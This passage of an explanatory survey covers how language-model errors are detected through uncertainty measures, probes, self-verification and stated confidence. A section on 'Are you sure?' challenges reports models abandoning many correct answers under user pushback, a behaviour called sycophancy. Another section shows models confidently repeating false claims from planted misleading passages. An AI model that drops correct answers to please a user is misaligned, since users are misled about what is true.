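### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

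Answers can also vary because the question is unclear. A model asked "When did the war end?" may answer 1918 or 1945, and both may be right. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't reveal which war the user meant.

In theory, one could separate the two by training the same model many times and comparing the versions. Kang and colleagues give the standard formula, which in words is

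total uncertainty = average entropy within each version + disagreement between versions.

If two versions of a model each answer 1918 half the time and 1945 the other half, their combined answers have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Each version also has an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement between versions is 0 and all the doubt comes from the question. If one version always gives a person's birthday as 3 March and the other always gives 9 May, the combined entropy is again 0.69, but each version has an entropy of 0, so all the doubt comes from missing knowledge. Anyone who repeatedly questioned only one of these versions would measure an entropy of 0 and conclude that there was no doubt.

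As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, semantic entropy does not distinguish between doubt caused by missing knowledge and doubt caused by an ambiguous question. It will flag a clear question the model can't answer, but also an ambiguous one it could answer. Separating the two by training a large model many times would be far too expensive.

Kang and colleagues describe one workaround that uses a single model. The software inserts the model's earlier answers into the prompt, asks again, and measures whether the later answers depend on the earlier ones. If the first answer has no influence on the second, the probability of the pair is the product of their separate probabilities. The further the pair's probability is from this product, the greater the estimated lack of knowledge.

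### Disagreement between different models

Models from different companies offer a cheaper substitute for retrained versions of one model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They score the similarity in meaning of each pair of answers and compute three quantities:

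own spread = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own spread

Suppose that similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for all others. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the spread of its own answers is 0. If only one of four other models agrees with it, the average similarity is 0.25 and the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it from cross-model disagreement. If a model's ten answers instead fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, their spread is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54. If all the other models always give the majority answer, the total drops to 0.40, because their agreement lowers the uncertainty.

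Hamidieh and colleagues call the spread among the model's own answers aleatoric, although the STARD10 answers show that it also includes doubt from missing knowledge. They present the total as a sum of two kinds of uncertainty, but this spread cancels out when the two are added, so the total measures only how much the model differs from its peer models.

For a fair comparison, each method used ten answers per question, either ten from one model or two from each of the five. On all ten tasks, the total had a higher average AUROC than the model's own spread. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), 0.14 on questions asked in conversation and 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest own spread, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than correct ones. Comparing models can therefore catch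 some of the confident errors that repeatedly questioning one model misses.

The results were weaker for two commercial models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which Kalai and colleagues tested abstention. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the measure was still little better than chance for that model.

Cross-model disagreement works best when a question has one correct answer and most of the models can produce it. Correct answers then match, while wrong ones usually differ from each other. It works badly for summaries, because two good summaries of an article can have little in common. It also fails when the models share an error. If a country has changed its prime minister recently, five models with the same earlier knowledge cutoff would probably all name the previous one, though a model trained on more recent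 text could reveal the error.

Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried more complex ways of choosing the models, but that taking models from different companies worked best. A system that does this is not strictly checking its own answers, since it needs access to several models and has to send each of them the user's question.

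### Classifiers that read internal activations

For each token, a network computes a long list of numbers at every layer, called a hidden state. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can record these numbers and train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise the patterns that accompany errors. Training requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and uses a function σ to convert the result to a probability between 0 and 1:

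P(answer is correct) = σ(w · h + b)

A probe needs only one answer and very little computation, and it can pick up errors that the model makes consistently. Zhou, Medina and Chawla trained probes for the three models they had scored by token probability. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the token score. On TriviaQA the gain was only 0.01 to 0.04. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each is the best of several versions and was trained and tested on questions from the same set.

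Probes often do worse on unfamiliar questions. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe averaged 0.69 and did worse when the training questions came from a different set. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A probe called SAPLMA scored higher than semantic entropy on trivia (0.85 to 0.80) but lower on claims in biographies (0.65 to 0.68). They also describe a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state, which avoids the extra computation of sampling but can't be expected to catch consistent errors.

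*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes uncertainty heads designed to work better on new topics. They use attention weights instead of hidden states. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one. For each token, an uncertainty head takes the attention to a handful of preceding tokens, from every part of the network, and the probabilities of the leading candidates for that token. A small transformer combines this information for all the tokens in a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. The language model itself does not change.

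To create training data, Shelmanov and colleagues asked each model for thousands of short texts, mainly biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o split the texts into claims and marked each as supported, unsupported or unknown. Marking the responses to 3,300 biography prompts cost about $100 per model. The module trained on this data has about 10 million parameters and adds 5% to the running time.

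The table reports the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) rather than AUROC, for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a module trained only on biographies. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are errors, and PR-AUC averages it as the threshold loosens to catch more errors. A random score would have a PR-AUC equal to the share of all claims that are errors, which varies between topics.

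| Topic of the text | Random score | Best method without training | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The module carries over to new topics, and in a separate test with Google's Gemma 2 it also worked in Russian, Chinese and German after training on English alone. But its average precision on books was 0.40, so most of the flagged claims were not errors. GPT-4o also marked the test claims, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, including any mistakes it made.

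Attention seems to be the reason for the improvement. The same design scored 0.58 on held-out biographies with hidden states alone, and 0.64 with attention and token probabilities. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), a summary for general readers, Shelmanov explains that a detector trained on hidden states tends to memorise which topics the model handles well rather than learn a general sign of confidence.

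Detectors can also influence the answer as the model writes it. *HADEMIF* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) feeds hidden states and output statistics into two small networks and uses the results to adjust the model's token probabilities. The networks add less than 2% to the number of parameters, but this method too requires full access to the model.

### What a closed commercial model still exposes

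Companies that sell access to a closed model always let customers see the text it generates and sometimes its token probabilities, but not its hidden states or attention weights.

| Signal | What the software must be able to see | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | Almost none |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text of the answers | Usually five to ten more answers, plus comparisons |
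| Disagreement between models | Text from several models | Answers from each model |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal numbers | Marked training examples, then about 5% for an uncertainty head |

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US bank BNY, compared 13 methods on three OpenAI models and the open Llama 3.3. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, returned the probability of only one candidate for each token, so the software could not measure how close the alternatives were in probability. The table gives AUROCs for four of the methods on GPT-5.4.

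| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities over all samples | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.630 |
| Combining several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
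| Regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

Semantic entropy performed at about chance level on four of the seven question sets, far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for older models. The immediate reason is that the sampled answers usually fell into a single group, which makes the entropy 0. Depending on the question set, this happened for 39–99% of the questions that the models got wrong.

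The models may not have been repeating exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the overall similarity of their texts, without checking whether each implied the other, so two financial summaries that differ in a single figure can easily count as the same. The graded measure in the table uses the same answers and similarity scores but does not group the answers, and it reached 0.750 on the summaries. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also found that how answers are compared makes a large difference. Over 18 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.610 in its published form and 0.726 with the paper's own comparison method.

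Token probabilities helped in many of the cases where all the answers fell into one group. In six of the seven question sets, the typical wrong answer in such a group had higher token-based uncertainty than the typical correct one. However, 21–56% of these wrong answers scored as more certain than the median correct answer, so neither repeating the question nor checking token probabilities would expose them.

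No method was best on every question set, and the best of the 13 on each set reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. The sets contained only 30 to 200 questions each, and on every set the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method. Other comparisons produce different rankings. The study of models that process images, for example, found that methods based on the meaning of repeated answers performed much better than token scores. A company that wants to use one of these signals would have to test it on its own model and kind of question.

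### When the supplied text is wrong

Many systems search for documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. Correct documents usually make the answers more accurate and more certain. A false document can also make a model certain of a wrong answer.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla studied this with questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which come with supporting passages. They had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but misleading versions of the passages. Each model then answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct one and 15 times with a misleading one. In one example, a model that had named Joe Biden as US president confidently named "Oliver Trump" after it was told that he had won the 2024 election.

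With misleading passages, the share of correct answers fell to near zero for many questions. The models were also consistent in their errors, so measures based on repeated answers would have raised little alarm. To measure certainty from a single answer, the researchers used the raw scores that a network assigns to candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities. With the K highest scores a₁ to a_K at a given position, the uncertainty is

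uncertainty = K / Σ (a_k + 1),

so higher scores mean less uncertainty. The researchers looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly by itself and mostly got wrong with a misleading passage. One might expect the conflict between the passage and the training data to raise the uncertainty. For Fanar, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, it instead became more concentrated at low values. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, which the researchers tested on only one of the two question sets, it stayed about the same. This is better than false certainty but still gives no warning.

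The prompt partly explains this result. It followed a template for real document-search systems and included an instruction to use only the supplied sources, so a model that repeated the false claim was following its instructions. Its low uncertainty correctly reflected how clearly the passage answered the question. Checking the answer against the passage would not have revealed the error either, and different models given the same passage would probably all have repeated its claim.

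The probes might do better, since they use more of the network's activity, but the researchers published scores for them only on ordinary question sets, not on the misleading passages. A model's own invention can also act as a misleading passage, because in a long conversation it becomes part of the input for the next answer.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A single score is of little use for a long answer, because a paragraph may contain nine correct claims and one invention. Generating the whole paragraph again and comparing the two versions doesn't help much either, because they may differ even if every fact in both is correct. For example, the second version of a biography may begin with the person's family instead of their profession.

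Farquhar and colleagues solve this by turning each claim back into a question. For a biography, the procedure is:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes several questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the questions for that claim.

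They tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers marked the 150 claims in these biographies true or false by hand. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the procedure takes a lot of computation. A biography contained about seven claims on average, so with two questions per claim the model has to produce 42 extra answers per biography. Uncertainty heads don't need these extra answers, because they score the claims from the activity recorded while the model wrote the text, but they still need another program to find the claims.

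Errors in long answers are harder to detect than errors in short ones. Kang and colleagues compared more than a dozen methods on two models, and no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.72 on claims from biographies, whereas the best reached about 0.85 on trivia questions. Part of the gap may come from grading errors, since the program that grades the claims can split a sentence badly, lose the context that a claim depends on, or misjudge whether the claim is true.

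Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided noisy marking by using tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices. A computer can mark every number without judging wording. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Token-based confidence was often informative about whole rows of a matrix, but it largely failed to separate correct from incorrect individual numbers. Noisy marking therefore can't fully explain weak results on long answers, although arithmetic errors may behave differently from invented facts.

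How researchers combine results can also make a method look better than it is. Amit and colleagues distinguish between comparing items pooled from all answers and comparing items within one answer. A method that gives high confidence to everything in an easy task and low confidence to everything in a hard one will do well in the first comparison, but it won't show a reader which parts of a single long answer to doubt.

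The researchers also found that models that reason step by step before answering are more accurate, but that their confidence is worse at ranking correct items above incorrect ones. When they inserted mistakes into the earlier part of an answer, the model made more errors later, and the effect depended mainly on how much of the whole preceding answer was correct.

The same difficulty affects agents, which are systems that carry out a long series of actions, such as searching for information and running programs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several of these signals on 15 combinations of models and tasks. The signals predicted failure poorly in the middle of a run and became more informative only near the end.

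## Can a model judge its own answer when asked?

The signals described so far come from software that measures a model's behaviour. A more direct method is to ask the model whether its answer is right. The standard ways of doing this go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly base models.

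### Three ways of asking

"Is this answer correct?" comes after the model has answered. The software puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, offers the options "True" and "False", and reads the probability that the model gives to "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). Other words also take up some of the probability, so the software may rescale the result:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

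If the model gives 0.6 to "True", 0.2 to "False" and 0.2 to everything else, P(True) is 0.75.

A model can be asked whether it knows the answer to a question before it gives one. The probability it assigns to knowing is called P(IK), for "I know". To train a model to produce it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know" to the training data. An extra output layer learned to predict the label, and the best prediction for this question is 20/30, or 0.67. P(IK) therefore estimates how often the model would answer correctly, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking numbers at random.

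In an ordinary chat window, a user can ask a model, "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" The answer the model writes is its stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues tried a version of this for P(IK), but they saw no major gains in early experiments and used the extra output layer instead.

### What the first experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and Lambada, a task in which a model supplies the missing last word of a passage. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. However, without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC.

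Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones. A model's own answers are particularly hard for it to judge, because it already gave them a fairly high probability when it generated them.

The model judged short answers considerably better when it was first shown several of its own answers to the same question. This helped less with programs and worked solutions in mathematics. In one prompt, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the listed answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The model then has to say whether Monroe is correct.

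P(IK) worked well on the kind of question used to train it. After training on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on Lambada. Training on every task except school mathematics raised the school mathematics score to 0.75.

P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% when the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Misleading hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), though less than good hints did.

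Kadavath and colleagues warned that post-training might weaken these results. A version of their model trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, although a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three tests. Later researchers compared self-assessment with cheaper signals, tested it on newer chatbots, and looked for its basis inside the network.

### Self-verification against a free baseline

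Self-verification needs an extra run of the model, so it is worth doing only if it improves on the information already available from the first run. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

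The models did not write their answers. For each option, the software computed the length-averaged log-probability and chose the option with the highest score. It then converted the scores into confidences:

confidence in an option = exp(its score) / Σ exp(score of each option)

This is the length-averaged baseline. A second baseline uses the summed log-probabilities. For example, if two options of three tokens each have summed log-probabilities of −3 and −6, the sums give the first option a confidence of 0.95, while the averages, −1 and −2, give it 0.73. Both baselines come from the run that chose the answer. For self-verification, Phalod showed the model the answer with the highest length-averaged score and computed P(True).

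The table gives the AUROC of each method with the standard wording of the verification prompt.

| Questions | Model | Length-averaged | Self-verification | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| | Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
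| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| | Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification was much better than the length-averaged score for three models. On TruthfulQA, it clearly helped only Qwen-7B. TinyLlama's 0.363 is well below chance, so it tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its correct ones.

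How well self-verification performs depends on the baseline. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, it beat the length-averaged score by 0.33 but the summed score by only 0.13. On TruthfulQA, the summed score beat self-verification for all five models. The comparison is not exact, because the summed score sometimes selects a different option and Phalod marked it on the options it selected.

The difference matters for abstention. If at most 10% of the answers Qwen-7B gives on ARC-Challenge may be wrong, it can answer 1% of the questions with the length-averaged score, 33% with the summed score and 46% with self-verification. On TruthfulQA, even with a limit of 20%, it can answer less than 1% of the questions with either the length-averaged score or self-verification, but 35% with the summed score. A developer who compared self-verification only with the length-averaged score would see a higher AUROC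 on TruthfulQA and add a second run, although the summed score was already available and performs better.

Self-verification greatly improved the ranking of Qwen-7B's answers on ARC-Challenge but raised the expected calibration error from 0.17 to 0.24. The prompt's wording also mattered. When Phalod presented the task as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548, which was below the length-averaged score, to 0.620, slightly above it. On ARC-Challenge, the two wordings gave similar results.

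Phalod suggests that a model may recognise weak reasoning but still accept a fluently written false statement. This would explain the gap between the two sets, but the sets differ in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

These results are weak evidence about how well the largest current models verify themselves. TinyLlama and DeepSeek answered 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model had also learned to reason in writing before answering, which the test didn't allow. Larger chatbots can work through an answer before judging it. Size probably helps, since self-verification improved markedly from Qwen-1.5B to Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge while the length-averaged score stayed the same. But size alone is not enough, because the DeepSeek model was slightly larger than Qwen-7B and did far worse.

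### Choosing among its own answers

A P(True) prompt with a single answer gives the model nothing to compare it with. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, developed the earlier idea of showing a model several of its own answers into a multiple-choice test:

1. The model gives its main answer and several additional ones.
2. An entailment model groups answers with compatible meanings, much as in semantic entropy.
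3. The software presents one answer from each group as an option and adds "None of the above".
4. The model chooses, and the probability of the letter for the main answer becomes its confidence.

With eight additional answers, the new method had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on trivia across seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 for plain P(True). On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the new method scored 0.82 to 0.85 and plain P(True) scored 0.61 to 0.80. Two additional answers worked nearly as well as eight.

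The grouping step keeps equivalent options, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", from splitting the model's probability. Without it, the scores on Natural Questions fell to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Unlike semantic entropy, this method scores a particular answer, so it can give a low score to an answer the model often repeats if the options include a better one. If all the sampled answers are wrong, the only right choice is "None of the above", but Kadavath and colleagues found that their models avoided this option too often, even after seeing 20 examples. The method also needs token probabilities.

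### Why stated confidence can differ from internal evidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal basis of stated confidence in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models separately to solve a problem and to rate their confidence without solving it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers like those described earlier, on the models' internal activity. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state.

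Both probes worked, so the activations contained information about both accuracy and the number the model was going to write. But the probes relied on almost unrelated directions in activation space. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In the Qwen model, the similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The model's stated confidence can therefore rise without any corresponding change along the direction that predicts accuracy.

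The right angle shows only that the two signals have no special alignment, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets. Even so, readings along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together across questions, so stated confidence may still help identify errors.

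Asking for an answer and a confidence rating in the same response made the alignment worse. Using a different measure of the two directions, Miao and Ungar found a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. They suggest that activity from working on a hard problem may be mistaken for confidence, but have not tested this.

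They then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated number by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + α × confidence direction

A positive α raises stated confidence and a negative one lowers it. For each question, the first probe estimated the chance of a correct answer. The software then chose the α that had produced about that level of stated confidence in earlier tests. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

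Unlike training a model to state better confidence, steering leaves its weights unchanged, but it requires access to the activations and a set of marked answers for the probe. An operator with both could show the user the probe's estimate directly, so making the model write that number adds little practical value. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can state its confidence poorly even when its network contains a better estimate.

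### Stated confidence in newer chatbots

Newer models gave much more informative confidence scores in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and dropped one whose answer was disputed. They asked the models to state their confidence with each answer and again in a separate request afterwards. They call the second score P(True), although the model writes it as text and the software doesn't use token probabilities.

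| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little. The results do show that a model's stated confidence can still be useful when requested in the same response as the answer, though this may not hold for smaller models. Agreement did badly because all three additional answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine cases and two of Claude's eight.

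Good discrimination again did not guarantee good calibration. When asked after answering, DeepSeek reported an average confidence of 78%, although 91% of its answers were correct.

The wording of the request affected the model's stated confidence even though the answers stayed the same. Meyer and colleagues tried a paraphrase and also asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Compared with the original wording, these versions moved 4–9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that withholds answers below this threshold would therefore show or withhold some answers depending on how the request was phrased.

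Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. The key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the model's correct answer of eight counted as an error. After the researchers checked every answer marked wrong, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Claude's from 88% to 92%. They did not describe checking the answers marked right, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

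Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write 100 claims about 20 people and give a confidence for each. Wikipedia articles supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the false ones, and one false claim had a confidence of at least 90%. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but a reader who saw 83% beside a false claim would have had little reason to check it.

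### Asking "Are you sure?"

Users are more likely to ask "Are you sure?" than to request a probability. The question is also a social cue, because people often ask it when they think an answer is wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. After each answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was correct.

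| Correct answers out of 200 | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers and corrected only six wrong ones. A user who took a changed answer as a sign of error would usually have been misled. Claude's answers were stable when it was asked the same question, but it abandoned 93 correct ones when told that it was wrong. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that training on human preferences can teach a model to defer to the user, a tendency known as sycophancy, but they did not test this cause directly.

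They also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. A correct answer earned that many points, a wrong one lost that many, and the final score was the average over all questions. Gemini scored highest, with 69.0, which Saadat and Nemzer interpret as good calibration. However, a model with Gemini's accuracy would also score 69.0 if it gave a confidence of 100 every time. The score depends so strongly on accuracy that it cannot show whether Gemini's confidence helped identify its errors.

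In *Who Flips?* (2026), models challenged with plausible arguments for wrong answers changed their answers more readily on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. A model can often check a mathematical answer by repeating the calculation, but a persuasive legal argument may be hard to refute without looking up the law.

### Is checking easier than answering?

A natural objection to self-verification is that a model that lacks a fact can't check an answer about it either, because asking a second question adds no new evidence. For example, outdated text about a former prime minister will affect both the model's answer and its judgment of that answer.

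Evidence from inside the network gives this some support. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between inventions that draw on what a model has learned about a subject and those that do not. The first kind produces internal activity that largely overlaps with that of correct answers, so standard detectors fail. The second kind produces different activity and is easier to detect.

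The objection is therefore strongest for myths, outdated facts and mistaken associations. It is weaker when the model has no information, because a model can recognise that it doesn't know something without knowing the answer. In the birthday example, a model that doesn't know the date can mark any proposed date as probably false and will nearly always be right.

Defenders of self-verification reply that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. This is true of some problems. Finding a whole number x for which x³ − x = 24 may take several attempts, but checking x = 3 only requires calculating 27 − 3 = 24. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on the answers it judged probably true exceeded its overall accuracy by a wider margin in larger models. They took this as a sign that judging had improved faster than answering.

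In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, writing a correct answer is also harder than judging one, but the judge is tested on errors picked at random. A model checking its own answers must catch errors it was likely to produce, which are harder to reject.

It is also unclear how much a model can learn about its own reliability that another model could not. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions it got right and about 0.41 on the questions only the other model got right. The difference suggests that the models had only a little self-knowledge.

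In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) studied three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all the questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. One reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs of difficulty in one model also predicted errors in the other.

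When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions on which the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over another model's in predicting its errors on factual questions, and none in mathematics. This may be because success on factual questions depends partly on what a particular model has memorised, while any capable model can recognise a difficult mathematics problem. A second model may therefore be just as good at predicting errors in mathematics. But these probes used only the question, so the experiment does not show how well either model could find a mistake in a finished solution.

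A signal that works for one skill may also fail for another. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that networks contain information about whether their answers are true, but that detectors trained on one skill do not transfer reliably to others. So a model's success at checking arithmetic is weak evidence that it can check dates or legal references.

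Judging a factual answer is easier for a model than producing one, mainly because the model can recognize the right answer when it is present. A model that first names Monroe as the third president may choose Jefferson when given both names. This can work when the training text contains the right answer and the model produces it at least occasionally. If someone asks for a birthday that is missing from the training text, the model may reject every date it has guessed, but it cannot find the right one by checking them.

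## Do prompts that ask for doubt or announce penalties work?

Most users can't retrain a model or read its internal activity, but they can change the prompt. The simplest change is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. This doesn't always work. The model that gave Kalai and colleagues three wrong birthdays had been told to answer only if it knew the date. The instruction also doesn't specify how sure the model should be before it answers. More precise prompts state the scores for correct answers, errors and abstentions, so the model could in principle work out when a guess is worthwhile.

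### When a guess is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, a number between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

score for abstaining = t

Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is greater than t, and a lower one when p is less than t. Grading by accuracy alone is the special case t = 0, in which any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining.

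Exams more often deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t), this threshold equals t, so the two scoring systems lead to the same rule.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Probability of being correct | Answering, if abstaining earns 0.75 | Answering, if errors cost 3 and abstaining earns 0 | Better choice |
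|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | No difference |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | Answer |

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. With penalties, the average score over a whole test is

average score = coverage × (accuracy among answers given − t) / (1 − t)

A model that answers 60% of the questions and gets 70% of those right scores 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.12 at a threshold of 0.75. It would have scored 0 by declining every question. A negative score always means that the share of given answers that are correct is below the threshold.

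### Four leading models with a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The added text gave the threshold t, set to 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, and the credit for abstaining. In a fourth version, with t = 0, they told the models never to abstain.

The table shows average scores when each error subtracts 1 point, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The last column adds the check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers conflict.

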